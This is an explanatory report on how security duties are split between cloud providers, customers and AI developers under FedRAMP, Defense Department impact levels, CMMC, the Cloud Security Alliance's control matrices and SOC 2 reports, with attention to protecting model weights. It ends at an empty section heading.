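FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025, and none used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of FedRAMP 20x used it either, although the pilot required some machine-readable material. FedRAMP called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because agencies have nothing to read until providers produce the files.

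To solve this, FedRAMP proposed in RFC-0024, published in early 2026, that new Rev5 packages would have to be machine-readable from 30 September 2026. A provider that still had not complied a year later would lose its certification. OSCAL would be one approved format, alongside any other public format that at least five certified providers agreed to use and maintain. FedRAMP would drop any format that no provider adopted within a year, a test that OSCAL would have failed in 2025.

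FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) reports that a significant majority of the providers and others who commented had deep concerns about complexity, after years of investment in a manual process, and that nearly all wanted more time. Few providers had tried OSCAL, so these are mostly complaints about the prospect of converting, but they are easy to believe. The Class D baseline has 409 entries, and AC-2 alone has twelve parts, each of which may need its own descriptions and identifiers.

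FedRAMP gave way on most of it. It limited comprehensive machine-readable data to Class D, moved the deadlines into 2027 and declined to build conversion tools, which it said would cost three to five times its budget or more. It referred providers to the OSCAL Foundation, a non-profit, for help. The rules that took effect in July 2026 replace Word and Excel templates with simplified JSON documents, with OSCAL as an optional alternative in some cases. The draft of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) still requires agencies' tools to handle OSCAL, even though providers do not have to produce it.

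The switch to plain JSON does not fix the gap check, because the decision record need not list the customer duties that a customer's plan would point to. FedRAMP also wrote in its June notice on the Rev5 baselines that the Secure Configuration Guide replaces the customer responsibility matrix and lets providers present customers' duties without a control-by-control template. The matrix is therefore unlikely to last even for Rev5 services. FedRAMP plans to work with agencies on standard baselines that separate provider and customer responsibilities, which could fill part of the gap if they appear.

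Commercial tools also lag behind the standard. ServiceNow's *CAM OSCAL*, the documentation for a widely sold compliance product, lists support for OSCAL 1.1.2, while NIST's formats have reached 1.2.3. The product handles catalogues, profiles, security plans and plans of action, but the documentation does not list assessment results as supported.

NIST has prototyped a file for responsibilities alone, based on a copy of the component definition. The *Shared Responsibility Model prototype-shared-responsibility-model XML Format Reference* describes the prototype as being "for evaluation purposes". A finished version could let a provider share its exports without the rest of its plan, and so remove the main obstacle to automatic checks.

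It could also suit an AI developer and its host, who have a similar problem. The host would not want to describe its defences to the developer in full, but the developer needs to know exactly which duties the host has left to it. Low adoption would matter less to them than to FedRAMP, because only two companies would have to agree on the format.

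## Defense Department impact levels and classified hosting

FedRAMP and OSCAL divide security work between a provider and a customer, but the US Defense Department adds a third party when it rents cloud services. The customer is the mission owner, the military office whose application or data is in the cloud. The third party is a cybersecurity service provider (CSSP), a Defense Department organisation that US Cyber Command authorises to watch military systems for attacks and respond to them.

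The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, writes separate security guides for cloud providers and mission owners. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the main scheme. A later release, dated 30 June 2026, mostly changed the rules on staff and buildings, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance vendor's summary. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the name the department now uses.)

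### The four impact levels

The department sorts information into impact levels by its sensitivity and the harm its loss would do. The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4 in 2015.

| Level | Information | Controls | Who may share the hardware | Provider's staff | Usual military connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone | Any nationality | Internet |
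| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | FedRAMP Moderate plus military additions | Mainly US governments and their contractors, with strong virtual separation | US persons | Private link to the department's unclassified network |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus military additions | Federal users only | US persons | Same as level 4 |
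| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus military additions and controls for classified data | Federal users only, on dedicated machines in an approved facility | US citizens | The department's Secret network |

CUI is unclassified information that a law or government policy requires agencies to protect. National security systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. "US persons" covers permanent residents as well as citizens.

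The military additions come mainly from Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets baselines for national security systems across the government. DISA also sets some values itself. Its January 2025 guide gives providers 30 days to deal with high and critical weaknesses and 90 days for moderate ones. The guide leaves availability largely to the contract, so a mission owner that can't tolerate an hour's outage has to negotiate that requirement itself.

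DISA separates customers for both technical and legal reasons. A flaw in the virtualisation layer could let one customer into another's data, and the police could seize a disk that holds both customers' files. At level 4, the provider must show that it can comply with a search of another customer's data without releasing the Defense Department's data. Level 5 requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, although in 2025 DISA marked that passage as under review.

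DISA's levels stop at Secret. Top Secret clouds come under the intelligence agencies' own rules, chiefly Intelligence Community Directives 503 and 705. Directive 503 requires an agency's authorising official to accept the risk of each system, and Directive 705 covers the secure rooms for the most sensitive intelligence. Instruction 1253 also applies to these clouds because they are national security systems.

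### Provisional authorisation

At impact level 2, the department accepts any service with FedRAMP approval at Moderate or High, though DISA can withdraw that acceptance by memo. From level 4 upwards, a service needs a provisional authorisation from DISA. Part of the department must sponsor the provider, and the provider's FedRAMP assessor tests the requirements the department adds to FedRAMP's. DISA's assessors then check that assessor's report, and DISA's authorising official decides whether to sign the authorisation.

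A Defense Department authorisation covers one cloud service, not the whole provider. AWS, for example, has approval at impact level 2 for its ordinary US East and West regions, levels 4 and 5 for its government regions, and level 6 for its Secret Region. The mission owner's authorising official must still sign a separate authorisation for the mission owner's system, much as a civilian agency does under FedRAMP.

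A provider normally needs the provisional authorisation before it can win a contract. At level 6 this can be circular, since the provider needs a cleared facility to get the authorisation and a classified contract to get the facility cleared. DISA therefore accepts that a newcomer at level 6 will get its authorisation after the award.

DISA can revoke the authorisation if the provider neglects its duties, and a service built on the provider's may then lose its own authorisation. A provider that loses its authorisation and won't or can't fix the cause may also be in breach of contract. However, DISA calls revocation "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the provider first. The threat of revocation is probably weaker than it looks, because a military office that has moved its systems to a cloud can't easily leave it.

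### The staff rules and Microsoft's escorts

In 2025 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. DISA's rules barred foreign persons from access at level 4 and above. Microsoft had US staff with security clearances, known as digital escorts, supervise the engineers, but the escorts often lacked the skill to judge their work.

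Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but the security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. A matrix entry making the provider responsible for screening its staff would have been accurate without revealing the use of escorts. Assessors have to ask how the provider does the work as well as whether the provider is responsible for it.

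Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems. In September the department limited the foreign staff who could work under escort to "personnel from non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to understand the technology they supervised.

InfusionPoints reports that the June 2026 release went further, treating every provider employee with access to the information systems as an administrator. These employees need at least a Tier 3 background investigation at levels 4 to 6, whereas level 4 previously required only Tier 2. Providers can still use escorts for people without electronic access, such as cleaners. InfusionPoints, which sells help with these rules, wants a gradual phase-in because providers can't control how quickly the government completes investigations.

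### Three parties and one control

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024) lists 31 security activities and who may perform each. Its original expiry date was February 2025, but a later department memorandum still cites it as amended. The list breaks down as follows:

- 17 activities, including penetration testing and malware protection, are open to either the department or a commercial company at every level.
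- 9 belong to the CSSP, including incident reporting and warning mission owners about new malware.
- 4 belong to the department but not necessarily to a CSSP. These include attacks by its own "red teams", which imitate an enemy.
- 1, the detection of suspicious behaviour by users, is open to companies up to level 5 but reserved for the department at level 6.

The table has separate columns for IaaS, PaaS and SaaS, but their entries are identical. It sets out who may do each job. The real responsibility matrix is a checklist that the mission owner has to draw up with the CSSP and the authorising official to settle who will do each one.

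The mission owner also remains responsible for the work of any company it uses. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) lists controls to address in the provider's contract. A related DISA rule requires the mission owner to write into the contract any extra safeguards needed to make up for the provider's weaknesses.

Incident reporting, control IR-6 in SP 800-53, involves all three parties. Suppose an Army office runs a logistics application on rented virtual machines at level 5, on a service it shares with other federal agencies, and the provider discovers an intruder. Reporting the incident and keeping the evidence would divide like this:

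| Task | Owner |
|---|---|
| Write the provider's reporting duties into the contract | Mission owner |
| Name the responsible CSSP in the department's register | Mission owner |
| Send a first report within an hour of confirming the incident, and list the missions affected | Provider |
| Decide the incident's category and severity | CSSP |
| Enter it in the department's classified reporting system | CSSP |
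| Save evidence from the virtual machines | Mission owner, with help from the other two |
| Save evidence from the systems underneath | Provider |

Every row has one owner, but the rows depend on one another. Of the three parties, only the CSSP can access the classified reporting system, so the provider cannot complete the reporting alone. If the mission owner never named a CSSP, the provider's report may reach nobody who is ready to act on it. The provider's one-hour reporting limit starts only after its security team judges the incident reportable, so a slow judgement does not break the rule. For a SaaS application, the provider would have to save whatever evidence the mission owner and CSSP could not.

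DISA's January 2025 guide is less clear about level 6. One passage requires providers to report all level 6 incidents to the cybersecurity service provider (CSSP) defending the mission. Another bars them from reporting directly to that CSSP about infrastructure dedicated to the department at levels 4 to 6. Under that passage, Cyber Command receives the report and then coordinates with others. A provider should settle which passage applies before it has an incident.

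### Frontier models on classified networks

Frontier models reached classified networks through the large cloud companies. In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud, cut off from the internet, for US intelligence agencies. In November 2024 Anthropic, AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies in Palantir's level 6 environment, hosted on AWS. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

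In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Anthropic sued in March.

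The lawsuit produced evidence about who controls a model in a classified cloud. Anthropic told the court that it could not see what users typed, and could not alter or switch off a model already running on the government's systems. It said an update would need approval from the government and the cloud provider. Anthropic had reason to stress this because the government feared it might interfere with the model during a war, but its account fits the design of these networks. Level 6 infrastructure is closed, so a model can run there only if a copy of its weights is inside, on hardware the host operates. OpenAI said its agreement kept its models in the cloud, with its safety systems in place and cleared OpenAI staff involved.

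Level 6 should protect that copy of the weights well, because the machines are separate, the host's staff are cleared US citizens, and the department may run penetration tests at any time in coordination with the host. But DISA designed these measures to protect the government's information, and the mission owner picks the level according to how sensitive that information is. The same weights could also be on a level 2 service that handles public documents, where FedRAMP Moderate is enough, and a thief would have good reason to target that copy instead.

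The reporting rules have a similar gap. A break-in at a system that holds government data must be reported, and that would normally include a theft of weights from a level 6 cloud. The reports go to the mission owner and the department's cyber defenders, but DISA's rules do not require notice to the model's developer. A developer that wants prompt notice needs a term requiring it in its contract with the host or with the company in between.

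DISA's rules for contractors and their subcontractors would cover part of the developer's work. The company with the military contract is responsible for the whole service and must pass the security requirements down to its subcontractors. If the developer's engineers needed access to a level 6 system, they would have to be cleared US citizens too. An AI company with an international staff may therefore have few people who can inspect its model there.

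### CMMC and the matrix for outside providers

Contractors also keep CUI on their own systems, which DISA's provider guide mostly does not cover. For example, a company that makes ship parts may have sensitive drawings on an office server. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks that such companies protect this information. Most contractors with CUI fall under its Level 2, which has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, a shorter list derived from SP 800-53.

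Small contractors often hire outside firms to run their computers or security. Under the CMMC rule, the contractor must record each such firm in its security plan, and the firm's service description and customer responsibility matrix must describe what each side does. Requirement 3.14.1, the counterpart of SI-2, covers correcting flaws. If the outside firm patches the laptops and the contractor's engineers patch the design server, the matrix should show that split.

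A cloud provider that stores CUI for a contractor needs FedRAMP Moderate approval or its equivalent. If an outside firm is not a cloud provider but handles CUI or the contractor's security data, the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's assessment. DISA says the level 4 and 5 baselines include all but two of the controls behind SP 800-171, but a contractor that buys a service at either level must still do everything the responsibility matrix assigns to the customer.

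CMMC's first phase, which began in November 2025, relies mostly on self-assessments by contractors. A senior official must affirm the result each year, and a false affirmation can expose the company to a fraud claim. The second phase would have required independent assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026.

The department suspended the second phase of CMMC in July 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work, and that small businesses faced costs of more than $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme and recommend changes.

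By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half of the respondents supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wanted a programme that depended less on assessments at a single point in time. The same complaint is reasonable for a responsibility matrix, which goes out of date when the contractor changes its software or IT firm.

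*CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the first phase remains in force and that contractors must still protect CUI. In the meantime, the department is relying on self-assessments and some government-led checks. The halt therefore removes the planned outside check on the contractor's half of the matrix, but little of the paperwork. A FedRAMP-approved cloud provider still has an independent assessor, while many of its defence customers will continue to assess themselves. The outcome could also matter for model weights, because section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act calls for AI security requirements that may build on CMMC.

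## The Cloud Controls Matrix and its AI version

A private company that buys cloud services has no FedRAMP or DISA to approve providers for it. Many such companies use the Cloud Controls Matrix, a free catalogue of controls that the Cloud Security Alliance has maintained since 2010. Unlike SP 800-53, it suggests an owner for each control. In 2025 the Alliance added an AI version, which treats the company that develops a model and the company that runs the computers as separate parties.

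### The suggested owners

Version 4.1 of the matrix, released in January 2026, has 207 controls grouped into 17 domains, up from 197 controls in version 4.0. *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* (Skoutaris, 2025) reports 11 new controls, so one old control must have been removed or merged into another. The largest domain, encryption and key management, has 21 controls, and the smallest, on moving data between providers, has four.

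Three columns beside each control give its typical owner under IaaS, PaaS and SaaS. The main spreadsheet marks the control as provider-owned, customer-owned or shared. The implementation guidelines that come with it split "shared" in two:

| Label | Meaning | A task that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-owned | The provider does all the work | Guarding the data centre |
| Customer-owned | The customer does all the work | Approving changes to its own software on rented virtual machines |
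| Shared (independent) | Each party does its own version | Background checks on staff |
| Shared (dependent) | One party's work relies on the other's | Finding out how an intruder got in |

In the last example, a customer investigating a break-in may get nowhere if the provider withholds its records of the machines underneath.

The Alliance makes providers exclusively responsible for data-centre security, but it expects customers to verify that their providers comply.

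### One encryption key, three services

Encrypted data is unreadable without a key, so whoever holds the key controls access. In the simplest arrangement, the provider creates and stores the keys. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Choosing the Right Key Responsibility Model* warns that the provider could then decrypt the data, subject only to its own internal controls. Control CEK-08 covers the alternative, in which customers manage their own keys.

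The work would typically divide like this:

| Service | Provider's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Offer a key service that works with its storage | Create the key, decide who may use it and replace it on schedule, or encrypt the data with its own software |
| PaaS | Offer the key service and run a database that can use the customer's key | Create the key and let the provider's database use it |
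| SaaS | Build customer-managed keys into the application | Set up a key if the application allows it |

An IaaS customer can manage keys without much help, because it controls the operating system and can run its own encryption software. A SaaS customer can manage its own keys only if the application's maker built that option. Otherwise, it has to accept the maker's keys or buy a different product.

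Under CEK-08, as reproduced in csf.tools' *CEK-08*, the provider "must provide the capability" for customers to manage their keys. A provider could meet this requirement even if no customer used the feature. The Cloud Security Alliance still treats the control as shared, because the feature doesn't protect data until the customer uses it. The guidance on csf.tools adds that the two parties should agree on the scope of customer-managed keys and write it into their contract.

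The Alliance illustrates the customer's responsibilities with an imaginary healthcare company that stores several hospitals' patient records on one cloud platform. The company encrypts all the records with a single provider-managed key, which it replaces once a year. Anyone who obtained that key could read every hospital's records. The Alliance recommends a separate customer-managed key for each hospital's database, replaced twice a year. The weakness lies in how the company uses the platform, so the provider may have met its own responsibilities.

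Customer-managed keys protect an AI developer's model weights in storage, but a running model normally needs the weights decrypted in the memory of a computer that the host controls.

### Why the owners changed

The Alliance's choice of typical owner for each control is a judgement, and it has revised many of these choices. Morozumi (2025), in *Question about Ownership change from 4.0.10 to 4.0.13*, noticed that many customer-owned controls had become provider-owned or shared, while the total number of controls was still 197. Skoutaris, the programme manager, replied that the Alliance had updated the columns in version 4.0.12 to match its new implementation guidelines, and did not mention any change in technology or law.

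The Cloud Security Alliance released those guidelines in mid-2024. On the alliance's panel that year, Kerry Steele of Coalfire said that the work had taken 14 months and that each of the largest cloud companies had reviewed the final draft. The guidelines give each label and the reason for it. The owners seem to have changed mainly because a group of experts went through the controls again, more carefully.

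Under the old labels, a customer might have duplicated work its provider was already doing, which wastes money but leaves no gap, whereas under the new ones it might drop a task that its provider never took on. The labels describe what is typical and bind nobody, so a customer moving to the newer version should compare every changed row with what its provider has agreed to do.

Morozumi had not found an explanation in the change log, although Skoutaris said the details were there. A customer that only downloaded the new spreadsheet could easily have missed the change.

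### Controls about the allocation itself

Six controls in the supply-chain domain govern how responsibility is shared. The table condenses their wording in the AI version, as given in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

| Control | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| STA-02, policy | Write and maintain a policy for applying shared responsibility, and review it at least once a year |
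| STA-03, supply chain | Apply shared responsibility throughout the supply chain |
| STA-04, guidance | Explain to customers how it applies |
| STA-05, ownership | Set out who owns every control in the matrix |
| STA-06, document review | Review and validate the documents |
| STA-07, implementation | Carry out its own share, and audit or assess it |

These controls let an auditor examine the allocation. A provider that has never written down who is responsible for what fails STA-05, however good its security is. FedRAMP requires the allocation in the paperwork for an individual service, while the Alliance also requires a standing policy for it.

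The six controls are still rather loose. STA-06 does not specify whose documents to review or how often. Under STA-07 each party assesses its own share, and none of the six requires the customer to accept the allocation. A provider could therefore comply by publishing a list of customer duties, even if no customer has read it.

The control numbers differ between documents. The Alliance's introduction to version 4.1 still lists these controls as STA-01 to STA-06 and identifies STA-04 as the one on ownership, but in the AI version STA-04 is the control on guidance. A contract that cites one of these controls should therefore give its title as well as its number.

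### The questionnaire and the public registry

The provider records the actual allocation for its service in the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), which turns the 207 controls into 283 questions. For each question the provider answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and states who owns the control. Two more columns describe how the provider does its part and what the customer must do.

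Those two columns come closest to a responsibility matrix, but both are optional, so a provider can answer "yes" and "shared" without describing either party's share. The ownership column's labels also only partly match those in the guidelines, which introduced the split between independent and dependent.

The Alliance has no equivalent form for customers. It suggests they copy their provider's questionnaire and add columns for their own answers, which is a sensible way to find gaps. The catalogue and the blank questionnaire are available in OSCAL, so a customer could automate some of the comparison if its provider supplied answers in the same format.

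Providers can publish their completed questionnaires in the STAR Registry, which anyone can search for free. Level 1 of the registry is a self-assessment, while Level 2 requires an audit by an outside firm, much as a SOC 2 report does. Steele said in 2024 that all the largest cloud companies had reached Level 1 and that many had reached Level 2.

A Level 1 entry proves that the provider has published specific answers. Customers can compare several providers on the same questions before talking to a salesperson. They can also ask for the answers to be written into the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach. A "no" is probably the most reliable answer in the registry, since a provider has little reason to report a weakness it doesn't have.

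A "yes" is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons as a matching entry in OSCAL. The healthcare company could truthfully say that it replaces its encryption keys even if it does so only once a year, which the Alliance thinks may be too seldom for patient records.

The Cloud Security Alliance also offers an optional service, Valid-AI-ted, which uses AI to score providers' questionnaires and awards a badge to providers that pass, according to its *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026). The software may catch a vague or incomplete answer, but it can't detect from a questionnaire whether somebody has switched off the logs.

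A Level 2 audit is better evidence because an outsider has looked at the provider's controls. But the auditor has some discretion, since the Alliance describes its auditing guidelines as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. The provider's audit also does not cover the customer's responsibilities. The Alliance is not a regulator and cannot fine a provider whose answers were wrong.

### Five roles in the AI Controls Matrix

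The Alliance released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 controls. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 controls in 18 domains and a questionnaire of 320 questions. Version 1.1 includes everything in version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix and adds 40 controls, such as logging what users send to a model and what it produces.

Two parties are not enough for most AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles:

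- The **cloud service provider** supplies the computers and other infrastructure.
- The **model provider** develops, trains and distributes the model.
- The **orchestrated service provider** runs a platform that connects models to a company's other systems.
- The **application provider** builds the product that people use.
- The **AI customer** uses the product, the platform or the service.

Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking assistant from a software company, which uses an AI developer's model through a cloud company's AI platform. The hospital is the AI customer, the software company is the application provider, and the AI developer is the model provider. The cloud company is both the cloud service provider and the orchestrated service provider. A matrix with only "provider" and "customer" columns would have to list the software company in both.

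For frontier weights, the AI Controls Matrix improves on the schemes for federal agencies. The developer is the model provider, the host is the cloud service provider, and one catalogue covers both the data centre's physical security and the training process. Narrower AI standards leave out much of the host's work. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and finds that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of the 247 controls, including those for physical security, to other standards.

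The guidelines are less helpful on how the developer and host should divide the work. "SSRM" stands for the shared security responsibility model, but the guideline for STA-02 expands it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management" and describes how to assess suppliers. Under STA-05, the advice specific to model providers is to divide ownership among their own data scientists, engineers, lawyers and customer staff. A developer could follow that advice fully without settling which controls its host owns.

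### What the AI matrix assigns for weights

The new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls. Bregkou lists the protection of model weights among the subjects it covers, but that is generous, because none of the 13 control statements mentions the theft of weights. The guidelines assign the shared duties as follows:

| Who has shared duties | Controls |
|---|---|
| Model provider and cloud provider | Security of the training pipeline |
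| Model, cloud, orchestration and application providers | Signing models and verifying the signatures |
| Everyone | Preparing for model failure |
| Model provider with the application provider, and sometimes the orchestration provider | Scanning model files; documenting models; validating the documents; analysing attacks; checking integrity; monitoring performance |
| Nobody (the model provider acts alone) | Minimum contents of the documents; hardening the model against attack |
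| Companies that use the model | Risks of open models; safe file formats |

The cloud provider appears in only three rows. The first requires it to manage passwords and other credentials securely and to monitor activity in the training pipeline. Both could help stop or detect a thief. The second requires it to verify signatures when a model moves, and the third requires it to set targets for performance and reliability.

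Signatures and integrity checks address tampering, not theft. An integrity check computes a short code from the model file and compares it with an earlier one. The codes differ if somebody has altered the weights, but they still match if somebody has only copied them, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

RAND has written controls that directly address the theft of model weights. One requires the weights to be encrypted and limits access to authorised people, and another bases that access on each person's role and privileges. A developer and host using the Alliance's matrix would have to either add rows like these or treat the weights as ordinary customer data and rely on the general controls for encryption, access and buildings, which cover many of the routes to the weights.

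The AI matrix handles the aftermath of a theft better. Its incident-response control requires a plan for notifying affected customers. The guidelines for all roles, including the host, extend breach notification to model parameters (weights). DISA's rules impose no such duty to the developer. The control itself sets no deadline, so the parties would still need to agree on one.

Companies can publish their answers to the AI questionnaire in the STAR Registry and seek an outside audit at Level 2. A developer that published exactly where its weights were and who could reach them would help thieves, so its public answers are likely to be vague on the points its host most needs to know.

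## Customer controls assumed in SOC 2 and ISAE 3402 reports

A customer that wants more than a provider's own answers to a questionnaire can ask for an attestation report, which in the cloud business is usually a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. In it, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the provider's security controls, following rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. A SOC 2 report has no responsibility matrix, but it may list things the provider assumes its customers do. The auditor's opinion then holds only for customers that do them.

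### What the reports cover

These reports grew out of financial audits. When a company pays an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor has to check the wage bill, but the controls over the calculation are at the payroll firm. To avoid a visit from every customer's auditor, the payroll firm hires one auditor and gives all its customers the report.

A SOC 1 report is the US counterpart of a report under ISAE 3402, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*, the board wanted a report that could serve as evidence in the customer's own audit under a companion standard, ISA 402. SOC 2 reports use the same method for security.

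| Report | Controls it covers | Standard the auditor follows | What the auditor measures against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Those that bear on customers' accounts | AT-C section 320 | Objectives that the provider states |
| ISAE 3402 | Those that bear on customers' accounts | ISAE 3402 | Objectives that the provider states |
| SOC 2 | Security, plus availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy if the provider chooses | AT-C section 205 | The AICPA's trust services criteria |

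The AT-C sections are part of the AICPA's attestation standards. The AICPA's standards board proposed revising these standards in early 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). SOC 2 also has separate criteria, DC section 200, for the provider's description of its system (Blanco-Best, *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, 2022). The trust services criteria specify results and leave the provider to choose the controls that achieve them.

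SOC and ISAE 3402 reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a vendor's guide, puts that period at three to twelve months. A provider could get a clean type 1 report for a control it introduced the week before. Even a clean type 2 report covers only the stated period and doesn't guarantee that no breach occurred.

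### The condition in the auditor's opinion

The AICPA calls the controls assumed of customers "complementary user entity controls", using "user entity" to mean a customer. When designing the service, the provider assumes that its customers will carry out these controls, and its own controls can't achieve their objective without them. In SOC 2, that objective is to keep the provider's commitments to its customers and meet the system requirements that follow from them.

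The auditor tests the provider's controls but not the customers'. If the description relies on customer controls, an ISAE 3402 auditor must state that the objectives can be achieved only if those controls work too, under the IAASB's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). The possible outcomes are:

| Provider's control | Customer's control | Objective | Auditor's opinion |
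|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Met | Clean |
| Works | Fails | Missed | Clean |
| Fails | Works | Missed | Qualified, if the failure is serious |
| Fails | Fails | Missed | Qualified, if the failure is serious |

The auditor has no reason to qualify the opinion, meaning to state a reservation in it, when only the customer's control fails. The customer can therefore have a clean report while its own data is exposed.

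*Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports* stresses the word "necessary" in the AICPA's definition, so a customer's task belongs on the list only if the provider can't meet its objective without it. A customer may have to train its staff to use the software properly, but the provider can often meet its objective without that training.

In *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, the accounting firm Wolf & Company distinguishes assumed controls from ordinary user responsibilities. Service agreements clearly set out the ordinary responsibilities, while the assumed controls are the provider's expectations and aren't always in the contract. That seems backwards, since the assumed controls are the ones the audit depends on. A customer could neglect a control that isn't in the contract without breaching any agreement, and may not know the control exists until it reads the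 report.

### Removing a departed employee's access

*Complementary User Entity Control (CUEC)*, by the software vendor Scytale, gives the example of a company that dismisses a developer who set up its automated tasks on an online service. The developer still knows the username and password, logs in and deletes everything. The service worked as it should, because the password was valid.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an online expenses system whose provider manages the accounts. The provider promises to disable an account within one working day of being told that the user has left. An employee leaves on 1 March, the company notifies the provider on 10 March, and the provider disables the account that afternoon.

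| Document | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's control, in its type 2 report | Disable accounts within one working day of a customer's notice | The auditor samples 25 notices and finds all 25 accounts disabled on time |
| Assumed customer control, in the same report | Tell the provider promptly when a user leaves | The provider's auditor does not test it |
| Customer's own audit file | The personnel department's list of leavers, set against the dates of the notices | One notice was nine days late |

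The former employee could still log in for nine days, yet the provider's report is accurate and clean. The provider's auditor would also miss a departed employee whom the customer never reported, because the auditor samples only from the notices the provider received.

If the expenses system affects the customer's accounts, ISA 402 requires the customer's financial auditor to find out whether the customer has the assumed control in place. A customer that receives a SOC 2 report for security reasons may have no such auditor. Its own security team then has to check for the control, unless a regulator or one of its own customers asks for evidence.

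Wolf & Company advises customers to decide whether each control on the list applies to them, check whether an existing control covers it, write down the answer and plan a fix for any gap. The result would be much like the customer's half of a responsibility matrix, but the customer has to draw it up, and the word "promptly" in the example sets no deadline.

The result changes if the customer's own administrator can disable accounts, as in many SaaS products. Criterion CC6.2 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a provider to remove the credentials of users who lose their authorisation, but only where the provider administers their access. Disabling the account of someone who leaves may then be an ordinary user responsibility that does not belong on the list. A cautious provider will probably include it anyway, but if the provider follows the definition strictly, a customer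 that treats the list as complete could miss the task.

### When the provider relies on another company

Providers also depend on subcontractors. The AICPA calls a subcontractor a subservice organisation if the provider needs the subcontractor's controls to meet the provider's objectives. Complementary subservice organisation controls are the controls that the provider assumes the subcontractor has.

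Under the inclusive method, the provider's description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description covers the subcontractor's services but not its controls, and the auditor does not test those controls, as the vendor Openlane explains in *Audit Principles and Concepts*.

Suppose a SaaS company keeps its servers in a data centre that another company operates, and carves that company out. The trust services criteria require limits on physical access, and the report would deal with them like this:

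1. The SaaS company's description states that the operator runs the building.
2. The description lists an assumed control, that the operator admits only authorised people.
3. The auditor tests what the SaaS company itself does, such as telling the operator which employees may enter and reviewing the operator's own audit report.
4. The auditor gives an opinion on the SaaS company's controls, on the assumption that the operator's controls work.

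When a software maker's report carves out its cloud operator, the auditor does not test the data-centre door for that report, even though the door matters to the security objective. *ISAE 3402*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, uses much the same example and calls a carve-out unfavourable for the customer. The inclusive method would be better for the customer, but the operator has to let the software maker's auditor test its controls. A large cloud company is unlikely to agree to that for each of the thousands of software makers on its machines. The AICPA's guide to SOC 2 has a model report for a carved-out subcontractor, the *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

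A customer can fill the gap by getting the operator's own report, if there is one. Ciferi's *ISAE 3402 Service Organisation Controls Guide*, written for financial auditors, gives the example of a carved-out subcontractor with no report, where the customer's auditor must document a response to the gap before signing off. If a report does exist, its list of assumed customer controls is addressed to the SaaS company, whose own customer usually can't tell whether anybody follows it. The same problem recurs at each step of a longer supply chain.

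An AI developer that sells access to its model from rented computers is in the SaaS company's position. If it carves out the host, its SOC 2 report won't cover tests of physical access to the data centre or of the virtualisation layer. The report may not cover protection of the weights very well either, because SOC 2 is about commitments to customers. A developer's customers care mostly about their own data, and the weights could be stolen without the developer breaking any promise to them. The host's report is probably more useful, because there the developer is the customer and the weights are part of the data the host has promised to protect.

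### How reliable the reports are

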